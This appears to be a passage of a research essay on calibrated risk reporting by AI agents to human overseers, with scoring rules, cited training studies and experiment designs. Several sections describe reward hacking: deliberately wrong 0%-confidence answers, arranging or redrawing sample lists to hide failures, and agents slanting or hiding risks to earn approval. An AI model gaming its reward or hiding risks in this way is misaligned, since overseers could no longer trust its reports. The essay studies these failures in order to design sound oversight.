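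*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The agent can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* = *p*. The average logarithmic score is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so it is also lowest at *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

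The two scores penalize wrong reports about rare failures very differently. The table shows how much each wrong report adds to the average penalty when the true risk is 2%.

| Stated risk | Added Brier penalty | Added logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | Unlimited |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.013 |
| 4% | 0.0004 | 0.006 |

The Brier score penalizes stating 0% when the truth is 2% no more than stating 50% when the truth is 52%. For an overseer who checks any action with a risk above 1%, the first error means skipping a worthwhile check, while the second changes nothing. The penalties are equal because the added Brier penalty is proportional to the average harm across overseers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first error misleads only overseers with thresholds below 2%, and the second only those with thresholds between 50% and 52%, but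 few real overseers of risky actions have thresholds near 50%.

The difference is also hard to detect. An agent would have to report on about 780 scripts before the average advantage of "2%" over "0%" was twice the typical error in that average.

### Adding a score to the training reward

In ordinary training, a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

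reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is now 1 if the answer is right. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of those paragraphs from many of the questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers among answers with similar confidence.

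| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other question sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and barely affected accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still 0.21, which is far too large for an overseer who has to tell 0.5% from 2%. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, the error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

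Training that scores a model's confidence also has to reward right answers, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Brier or logarithmic score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

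The weight given to the Brier score also matters. If it counts *k* times as much as a right answer, a model with a chance *p* of being right earns at most *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) on average. With *k* = 1 this is *p*², so the model always gains by improving its answer. With *k* = 2 and *p* = 30%, it is −0.12, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0. When Tan and colleagues set *k* to 2, accuracy on one question set fell from 63% to 53% for the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% for the hardest. Accuracy fell to almost nothing on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another.

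Developers therefore can't make the Brier score more sensitive to rare failures just by increasing its weight. A logarithmic score with a small weight worked in the same experiments. In theory, it is safe from deliberate mistakes only for confidence above 1/203, or about 0.5%. Tan and colleagues suggest limiting reports to between 0.5% and 99.5%. An agent with that limit could still tell an overseer that a risk is below 1%, but it could not distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%.

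The same loophole would be dangerous in an agent that acts, because the agent could predict a deletion and then write a script that causes one. Developers could avoid this by scoring the agent's predictions about another agent's scripts, whose results it can't influence.

### Scoring at the thresholds that matter

Tan and colleagues also base rewards on a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer scores 1 point, a refusal to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering scores better on average than refusing only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* at 99%, a wrong answer loses 99 points.

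This quiz has the same structure as the overseer's decision. Skipping the check on a harmless script saves 10 units, while skipping it on a harmful one loses 990 units more than checking would, or 99 times the saving. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the quiz over many values of *t*, with any positive weights, produces a reward that favours both the best answer and the true estimate of its chance of being right. A developer could therefore put most of the weight on the thresholds overseers actually have, perhaps risks between 0.1% and 10%. Nobody in this line of work has trained a model on failures that rare.

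The weights also affect which mistakes a model tends to make. Reporting the true estimate is still best under each of these rewards, but some penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence, and models trained with those were generally more overconfident. For the script, a needless check loses at most 10 units and skipping a needed one can lose up to 990, so weights that penalize understating a risk more than overstating it would suit the overseer.

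### Training on events instead of quiz questions

Reporting risk is closer to forecasting than to answering quiz questions, because an agent has to predict what will happen. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter forecasting model that, after training with a proper score, was as accurate as larger frontier models and better calibrated. The survey also notes that developers could instead correct a model's probabilities after training, and calls for comparisons that give both methods the same data and compute.

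*GPU Forecasters* (2026) comes closest to an agent that predicts the effect of its own action. The model forecasts how much a change to a program will speed up the program on a graphics chip. It assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speedup, and its reward depends on the measured speed. One version penalizes probability on a range far from the result more than probability on a neighbouring range. Developers could train an agent in the same way to predict how many records a script will delete, by running the script on copies of databases to get the results.

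Other variations change what the reward measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses both the confidence a model states during its reasoning and the confidence it gives with its answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the right-or-wrong result with a target based on entropy. A graded target like this might help with rare failures, because a single yes-or-no result gives little information about a 2% risk.

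### Scoring a set of samples

If an agent shows the overseer twenty outcomes, a reward that compares each one separately with the real result will teach it to repeat its best guess. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, score the whole set instead. For *N* predictions *x*ᵢ of a quantity that turns out to be *y*, the penalty is

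(1/*N*) Σᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *y*| − (1/2*N*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|.

The continuous ranked probability score for a set of sampled predictions combines their average distance from the actual result with a credit for how spread out they are. Each prediction's reward is the amount by which the set would score worse without it.

In their example, a model predicts 3, 4 and 8, and the true value is 5. Squared error ranks the 8 last. Under the new reward, the 4 and the 8 each get 0.36, while the 3 gets 0.11. The 8 scores well because it is the only prediction above the true value.

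Park and colleagues trained models to predict how long programs run, how much memory they use and several properties of molecules. After adjusting every model's spread in the same way, they checked how often the true value fell inside each model's 90% interval. The share differed from 0.9 by an average of 0.42 after training on squared error, 0.15 after training on examples, and 0.03 after training with the new reward.

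For a yes-or-no event, this penalty is the Brier score of the share of samples that show a failure, and short lists of samples distort it. If the model draws failures at a rate *q*, sampling error adds *q*(1 − *q*)/*N* to the average penalty. The model can reduce this term by drawing fewer failures than it should. With 20 samples, it minimizes its average penalty for any risk below 2.5% by never showing a deletion. A 20-dot plot also misses risks below 2.5%. With the 12 samples that Park and colleagues used in training, the limit is 4.2%.

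Meteorologists have a correction for this. As *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) explains, a fair score favours sets of forecasts whose underlying distribution matches that of the real outcomes. For a list of *N* outcomes with *k* deletions, it is

(*k*/*N* − *a*)² − *k*(*N* − *k*)/(*N*²(*N* − 1)).

If the model draws each outcome independently, its best strategy is now to draw deletions at their true rate.

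Scoring outcomes described in words, such as "March invoices deleted", requires a measure of how far apart two outcomes are. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses the energy score, a proper score that depends only on the distances among the samples and the real outcome. For database scripts, the distance between two outcomes could be the difference in the hours of repair work they require.

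### Keeping the draw out of the model's hands

The correction fails if the model can arrange the list as a whole. Suppose the risk is 2% and the model writes twenty lines in one reply. If it draws each line independently at the true risk, its average fair score is 0.0196. If it instead includes exactly one deletion in every list, the average improves to 0.0180 (lower is better), although the list now implies a risk of 5%. Including exactly one deletion improves the average score for any risk below 10%.

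Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, found this problem in weather forecasting. Some programs adjust a set of forecasts together, so each adjusted forecast depends on the others. Training these programs on a fair score improved the score but made the forecasts spread too widely. Roberts solved the problem with a program that adjusts each forecast without access to the others. Its forecasts stayed reliable when it was trained on sets of 3 or 9 forecasts and then used on sets of 9 or 100.

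This is a reason to have ordinary software make an agent's draws, either from a distribution the model states or by calling the model separately for each outcome. The software should also fix the number of draws in advance and show all of them. An agent that could discard a list and draw again could hide failures without inventing any outcomes. At a 2% risk of failure, a list of twenty outcomes has a 67% chance of containing no failures. One redraw would raise the agent's chance of getting such a list to 89%, and two would raise it to 96%.

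A model can also list different possibilities with a probability for each. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Puri, Damani and colleagues trained a model to name three diagnoses and its confidence in each. They rewarded correct diagnoses and subtracted the average Brier score from the reward. The calibration error for the whole set was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model rewarded only for correct diagnoses. A model trained this way also gives more varied answers in one reply than an ordinarily trained model gives when asked the same question repeatedly, because the ordinary model tends to repeat the same answer.

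On hard trivia questions, the error for the set was still 0.44. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. An agent that listed possible script results in this way would assign no probability to a failure it hadn't listed. Its report could include a line for "something else" with its own probability, and the developers could score that line too.

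### Scoring the reader's forecast

A well-calibrated number helps only if the reader understands it. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore score what a reader concludes from a text. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts. Their training method has four steps.

1. The researchers take trivia questions with known answers and turn each into a request for a paragraph on the subject.
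2. The model writes many paragraphs for each request. A second model merges them into one, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared, and the first model trains on these summaries.
3. The researchers train a simulated reader. One part of it extracts every possible answer from a paragraph, and another gives each answer a probability.
4. The model writes new paragraphs. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gives to the right answer, with penalties if the reader's probabilities don't add up to 1 or the model drifts too far from its earlier writing.

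After this training, the model wrote a paragraph about a novel in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, giving *Treasure Island* a 75% chance and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. SelfReflect would compare such a paragraph with the model's own answers, whereas this reward compares the reader's forecast with the truth.

People then read the paragraphs and made forecasts, with instructions to ignore what they already knew. Their calibration error was 0.40 when they read paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, 0.16 after the summary step and 0.12 after the full training. Their accuracy was about 60% with both the factual model and the fully trained one. On biographies, which the training did not include, the error for individual claims fell from 0.60 to 0.27.

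The simulated reader's task was easy because most of the confidence statements were percentages it could copy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) later studied vaguer wording in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They collected 50,000 human ratings of how confident 10,000 hedged sentences sound. A small program trained on such ratings predicted the average rating of new sentences with a typical error of 7 points out of 100. But the researchers kept only 12,762 of the ratings, partly by discarding those far from the average, so individual readers probably disagree much more than this error suggests. Fine-tuning a model on the study's data improved the calibration of its wording.

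Damani and colleagues describe an earlier method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues that rewards a speaking model according to how confident a listener becomes in its answers. All of these methods reward a model based on what the reader believes, and none trains a model on the decisions of people who oversee an agent.

### When rewarding the decision rewards exaggeration

If readers take reports at face value, rewarding a model for the accuracy of their forecasts favours the same report as rewarding it for an accurate number. The two rewards favour different reports when readers misjudge risk or give it the wrong weight. Suppose overseers order a check only when they treat the risk of a deletion as above 1%, but they act as if the risk were a quarter of what they see in a long list of outcomes. If 2% of the outcomes are deletions, they treat the risk as 0.5% and skip the check. A model rewarded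 for right decisions would learn to show deletions in more than 4% of the outcomes so that the overseers order the check.

A reward for the overseers' beliefs would not have this effect if they could still estimate the share correctly, as people in the gamble experiments usually could. With stated percentages, the distortion could be in the opposite direction. Overseers who overweight small probabilities as much as people typically do in gambles would check any script with a stated risk above 0.14%. Approving a script with a 0.5% risk is the right decision, but to get them to approve it, the model would learn to state a risk of 0.1%.

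A single threshold also does nothing to limit the exaggeration. Showing 5% earns the same reward as showing 100% if both lead the overseer to order the check, so the report could turn into a bare "safe" or "unsafe". Developers could limit this by varying the costs between training examples without revealing them to the model. If overseers act as though the risk is a quarter of what they are shown, the best report of a 2% risk would then be 8%.

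The argument for such a corrected report is that a report is meant to lead to a good decision. In this example, the company loses an average of 10 units per script when the report gives the honest 2%, and avoids that loss when it gives the corrected 8%. Also, no way of presenting a risk is neutral, because icons, counts and percentages can lead to different choices. A developer who refuses to correct for this is therefore still choosing which errors overseers will make.

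I think the case for faithful reports is stronger, mainly because a correction has to suit readers whose errors differ.

An overseer who weighs risks correctly would take the 8% literally, and would order needless checks whenever their threshold for ordering a check was between 2% and 8%. It is also uncertain whether the correction should raise or lower the reported risk, because published analyses disagree about whether people underweight or overweight the rare events they have sampled.

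Training an agent to overstate risks that overseers underweight can also stop working once the overseers notice. If they saw that actions reported as 8% likely to fail did so only 2% of the time, they would start to read 8% as 2%. If they still gave that 2% a quarter of its proper weight, the next round of training would push the report to 32%. Auditors would find the agent's reports badly calibrated, and could not easily tell whether it had misjudged the risk or exaggerated it. An agent that has learned to slant its reports towards whichever decision earns more reward could also learn to hide risks if approval ever earned more.

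### Correcting in the open

Developers can help overseers decide well without changing the agent's risk estimate. For example, the agent could report a 2% risk, and the interface could add, "This is above your 1% threshold. Checking saves 10 units on average." The interface could also make the check the default for any script above the threshold. If it showed extra failures to make the risk more vivid, a label could read, "Deletions appear here four times as often as we expect. The estimated risk is 2%." The overseer could then see the adjustment and switch it off, and the agent's log would still contain the original number.

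*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) similarly separates a model's beliefs from its decisions. The training teaches the model to choose an action based on its stated belief and the consequences of each option, without changing the belief itself. The model also learns to withhold a decision when it has a probability but lacks the value of an outcome. An agent trained this way could report a 2% risk and then either recommend a check or, if it hasn't been told, ask what the records are worth.

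Developers could still use a reward for good decisions to train the model to choose the form of the report, such as a percentage, a count or a grid of icons, while software ensured that each form showed 2%. This too is a proposal, and it would need data on how real overseers decide, because a simulated reader that copies percentages would do equally well with every form.

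## Testing whether overseers judge the risk correctly

An overseer who approves too many dangerous scripts may have received a bad risk estimate or used a good one poorly. Developers need to test for each problem separately. They can check the agent's estimates by comparing its stated probabilities with what its actions did, and check the overseer's judgment by comparing the overseer's estimates and decisions with the actual risk.

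### Checking stated risks against events

To test the number, developers can collect all the actions that the agent rated at 2% and count how many failed. If *q* is the stated risk and *p* the true one, the number of actions they need is about

*n* = [1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − *q*)².

This formula uses the usual 5% chance of a false alarm if the stated risk is right, and the usual 80% chance (called the test's power) of detecting the error if it is wrong.

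| Stated risk | True risk | Actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 85 |
| 2% | 4% | about 480 |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 1,970 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

In 480 actions, the developers would expect about 10 failures if the agent's stated risk of 2% is right and 19 if the true risk is 4%. If they counted 16 or more, they would conclude that the stated risk is too low. Smaller errors take more actions to detect, about 1,750 if the true risk is 3%. The test also needs more actions if failures cluster, because ten failures in one session are weaker evidence than ten in separate sessions.

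Developers need to know the result of every action, including what would have happened if the overseer had not stopped it. If they count only approved actions, they leave out the ones that looked dangerous, and the agent may seem to overstate its risks. Running the stopped scripts on a copy of the database would supply most of the missing results.

### The best decision a report allows

Testing overseers requires a standard for good decisions. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, take theirs from statistical decision theory. An experiment needs an uncertain state (such as whether the script deletes needed records), a choice of actions, a payoff for each action in each state, and a known relationship between the report and the state. Researchers can then work out the decision of an ideal user who reads the report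 perfectly, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the best average payoff. They compare real people's decisions with the ideal user's rather than with what happened.

Suppose the overseer knows that four in five clean-up scripts have a 0.5% risk of a deletion and the rest have a 2% risk. As before, a check costs 10 units and a deletion costs 1,000. If the report on a riskier script states "2%", the ideal user orders the check, and an overseer who approves the script without one loses 10 more units on average than the ideal user.

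Another overseer gets twenty random outcomes for the same script, and all of them are clean. A clean list appears for 90% of the safer scripts and 67% of the riskier ones, so the chance that this is a riskier script is

0.2 × 0.67 / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 16%.

Scripts with a clean list therefore have an average risk of about 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the ideal user approves them. An overseer who read "2%" makes a mistake by approving this script. For the overseer who saw the list, approving it is the best available decision, and the resulting loss comes from the report.

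This result depends on the mix of scripts. In the earlier example, with a record of one deletion in 50 similar scripts, a check was still warranted after a list of twenty outcomes with no deletions. Researchers can't count approval as a mistake if they haven't told participants the mix.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, turn this standard into a scale. The bottom is the performance of an ideal user who never sees the report and so makes the same choice every time. The top is the performance of an ideal user who sees the most informative report in the experiment.

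| Report | Ideal user's decision | Average cost per script |
|---|---|---|
| None | Approve every script | 8.0 units |
| Twenty random outcomes | Check if any outcome is a deletion | 7.7 units |
| A hundred random outcomes | Check if two or more are deletions | 7.2 units |
| The exact risk | Check at 2%, approve at 0.5% | 6.0 units |

Stating the exact risk can reduce the average loss by up to 2 units per script, while showing twenty outcomes can reduce it by only 0.3. Suppose that people who read the exact risk end up with an average loss of 7.2 units, and people who see twenty outcomes end up with 7.8. The exact risk is the better report, but its readers lost 1.2 units more than if they had made the best use of it, while the other group lost only 0.1 more. Training or a clearer layout might help people who read the exact risk, but those who saw twenty outcomes could gain almost nothing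 without seeing more.

How impressive a result looks also depends on how well people could do without the forecasts. In the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people with 50-dot plots earned 97% of the best payoff. Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the forecasts and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned 90% to 96%, depending on the scenario. Using the forecasts perfectly would have raised that person's pay by only 2% to 7%, so participants had little reason to study them.

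### Finding where the loss arises

Hullman, Kale and Hartline separate four ways of falling short of the ideal user. With the clean-up scripts, they would look like this:

- Prior loss: the overseer thinks that most scripts are dangerous, although the instructions say otherwise.
- Receiver loss: the overseer misses "March invoices deleted" halfway down the list.
- Updating loss: the overseer sees one deletion in twenty outcomes and concludes that the risk is 5%, ignoring how common the safer scripts are. The ideal user's estimate is 1.1%.
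- Optimization loss: the overseer believes the risk is 2% and approves the script anyway.

The choice between approving and checking can't separate these on its own, so the experiment should also ask overseers to estimate the chance of a deletion, since their decision depends on it. In the fantasy sports game, people's decisions had been better than their probability estimates would suggest. Kale and colleagues had asked how often the team would score more points with the new player than without, but the prize depended on the chance of winning with the player. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the game and found that the estimates, once corrected for consistent errors, contained much of the information needed for good decisions. People had apparently learned a good deal from the charts but struggled to express it when asked a less relevant question.

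Many experiments on AI advice don't meet these requirements. Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision. Only 7 consistently graded decisions by the rule that determined participants' pay. If people earn a flat fee and the researchers later count every needless check as an error, a cautious participant looks biased even though their caution was reasonable given what they had been told.

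### Why trust and agreement are poor measures

Researchers often ask people how much they trust an AI or how confident they feel. A report can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as the interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did. People might also say they trust an AI more after seeing a short list of outcomes than after seeing a stated risk, because most short lists contain no failures and look reassuring.

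Counting how often the overseer's decision matched the result is no better. With the mix of scripts above, an overseer who approves everything matches the result 99.2% of the time. The ideal user, who knows each script's exact risk, checks one script in five, and nearly all of those would have been harmless, so this user matches the result only 80% of the time. Yet the ideal user's average loss is 6 units per script, compared with 8 for the overseer who approves everything.

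The rate at which people follow the AI can also be misleading. Suppose the agent recommends approving every script, and two overseers each follow it 80% of the time. Without the recommendation, both would have checked every script. One approves all the safer scripts and checks all the riskier ones, for an average loss of 6 units. The other chooses which scripts to approve at random, for an average loss of 8.4 units. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* calls the difference discrimination loss, because it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. The paper distinguishes this from reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.

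The two losses need different remedies. In an earlier experiment with law school admission questions, people followed an AI's answers too often, and the researchers suspected that this was why explanations hadn't helped. A reanalysis using the framework found that excess reliance caused very little of their loss. Most of it came from failing to tell good answers from bad ones, and a general warning to trust the AI less would not fix that.

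### An experiment on report forms

Researchers have begun to test approval decisions directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 actions using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, one listing them by time and the other organizing them around their combined consequences. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gave each participant 18 actions, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far, which made it possible to measure both needless refusals and dangerous approvals. No published study appears to have compared stated risks with sampled outcomes in this setting while varying the failure rate, the number of samples and the number of decisions.

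Such an experiment could use the clean-up scripts, costs and mix of risks given above. Each participant would get one of eight reports, shown here for a script with a 2% risk.

| Report | Information in it |
|---|---|
| "2%" | Exact risk |
| "20 in 1,000" | Exact risk |
| 200 outcomes on one screen, 4 of them deletions | Exact risk |
| The same 200 outcomes, one at a time | Exact risk |
| "2%", followed by 20 random outcomes | Exact risk |
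| 20 random outcomes on one screen | Partial evidence |
| The same 20 outcomes, one at a time | Partial evidence |
| A count, such as "None of 20 random outcomes was a deletion" | The same partial evidence |

Comparing "2%" with 20 random outcomes would show which report leads to lower costs, but not whether the difference comes from the form of the report or from missing information. To isolate the effect of form, researchers should compare reports that contain the same information. They would therefore show each set of 20 random outcomes to three people, each in a different form. They would tell people who see 200 outcomes that the share of deletions among them equals the risk. Everyone would read the same description of what a deletion destroys, because otherwise only the people who saw sampled deletions would know.

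A short version would approximate a one-off decision. Each person would judge five scripts, four at 0.5% and one at 2%, in random order and without learning any results. In a long version, each person would judge 50 scripts and learn after each one whether it deleted records or, if they had checked it, would have. Including checked scripts in this feedback means that people's choices don't affect which results they see. About two thirds of participants would see no deletions in 50 scripts, so each sequence of results should appear once in every group to prevent chance differences from favouring one report.

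The main measure would be the average cost of each person's decisions, calculated from the true risks, minus the ideal user's cost with the same report. Bonuses should follow the same calculation. They should also start from what someone could earn without reading the report, so that careful reading makes a noticeable difference to pay. Three further measures would help explain the result:

- The person's estimate of how many of 10,000 scripts with this report would delete records. A scale of whole percentage points could not separate 0.5% from 1%. A proper scoring rule would reward honest answers.
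- The person's decision if the check cost 50 units instead of 10. Someone who understands a 2% risk would now approve the script, while someone who has only become cautious would still check it.
- In the long version, the change in approvals between the first ten scripts and the last ten.

Researchers should look at approvals of both the scripts with a 2% risk and those with a 0.5% risk. A report that reduces approvals at 2% may just make people more cautious about everything. If it improved their judgement, they would approve fewer scripts at 2% without approving fewer at 0.5%.

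### How many people it needs

For a comparison of two approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people per group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

again with 5% significance and 80% power. If 45% of one group and 55% of the other approve the riskier script, this gives 389, or roughly 400 per group. The short version with eight reports would then need 3,200 people. A difference of 5 points would take about four times as many.

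Testing every pair of reports would produce false alarms, so the researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance. Four would cover most of what a developer needs to know: "2%" against 200 outcomes shown on one screen; the same 200 outcomes on one screen against showing them one at a time; 20 outcomes against a count of them; and "2%" alone against "2%" with samples. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among these four tests raises the required group size to about 550.

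Having each person make several decisions reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because the same person tends to decide the same way each time. If each person makes *m* decisions with a correlation of *r* between them, those decisions count as *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, the ten riskier scripts in the long version count as 2.7 independent decisions per person, and about 150 people per group would be enough for a single comparison. By the same calculation, a study with 20 people per group and 12 decisions each, like *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

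### Models as overseers

Using AI models as overseers costs far less than testing thousands of people. Models also supervise other models in practice, so their own performance is worth measuring. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five models watch recordings of agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. It could intervene once per run and did not know how the run would end. Without intervention, 62 of the 87 runs would end in failure.

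To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the agent's action, then let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement action and five times from its own original action. They subtracted the second success rate from the first, so a supervisor got no credit if the agent would have recovered anyway. Supervisors also lost 5 points for each intervention. The five supervisors averaged between 18 and 29 points per run.

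All five models intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed mainly in how well they chose when to intervene and what correction to give. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the agents' success rate by 45 points when it saw complete runs and knew that they had failed, but by 31 points when it watched the same runs live. The other three models that did both tasks showed no significant gap. A test of human overseers should likewise ask for their decision before they know the result.

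These scores may not hold when failures are rare, because 71% of the runs were failing. The supervisors intervened in 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going to succeed. At those rates, if only 2% of runs were failing, 67% to 94% of their interventions would be false alarms. *ReplayRCA* didn't give the supervisors risk estimates in different forms, so it can't show which form works best, even for model supervisors.

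### What models can't show about people

Models respond differently from people to the change the experiment is meant to test. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, with either stated odds or a history of 20 or 100 outcomes. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. People's choices barely correlated with that rule (0.14), partly because the researchers had picked gambles that lead people to depart from it. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was 0.42.

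When outcome histories replaced stated odds, people chose the gamble with the higher average payoff more often, while all the leading models chose it less often. A developer who tested reports on these models could therefore wrongly conclude that lists of outcomes make people's decisions worse. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so the direction of the effect could differ for a rare deletion, which is also a reason to test reports on people.

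Substituting models for human overseers is no safer in the long version of the test. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that models and people both give rare events too little weight when they choose repeatedly and see the results. The models did so because they relied heavily on the latest outcomes. People tended to change their choice after a surprise, but the models did not. Models and people could therefore have similar approval rates over 50 scripts but react very differently to the first deletion.

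Simulated participants can mislead even when they are used only to filter for promising ideas. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of models on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, a positive result from it would be no evidence that a report form works. Models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes and to give less varied responses than people do.

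Researchers can still use simulated participants to find confusing instructions before paying human ones. They could also use a reasoning model that reliably picks the option with the better average payoff to check whether a report contains enough information to make the best decision.

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of data. They collect answers from *n* people, have a model predict those same answers, and have it predict the answers of a much larger number of imaginary participants. The estimated average is then

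human average − *λ* × (model's average for the real people − model's average for the imaginary ones),

where *λ* is a weight that shrinks towards zero when the model predicts people badly. This keeps the model's errors from biasing the result, provided that the real and imaginary participants represent the same population. The savings have been small. In a study of moral dilemmas that Hullman, Broska and colleagues cite, 100,000 predictions made 10,000 human decisions worth at most 11,275. With a similar gain, an experiment that needs 400 people per group would still need about 355.
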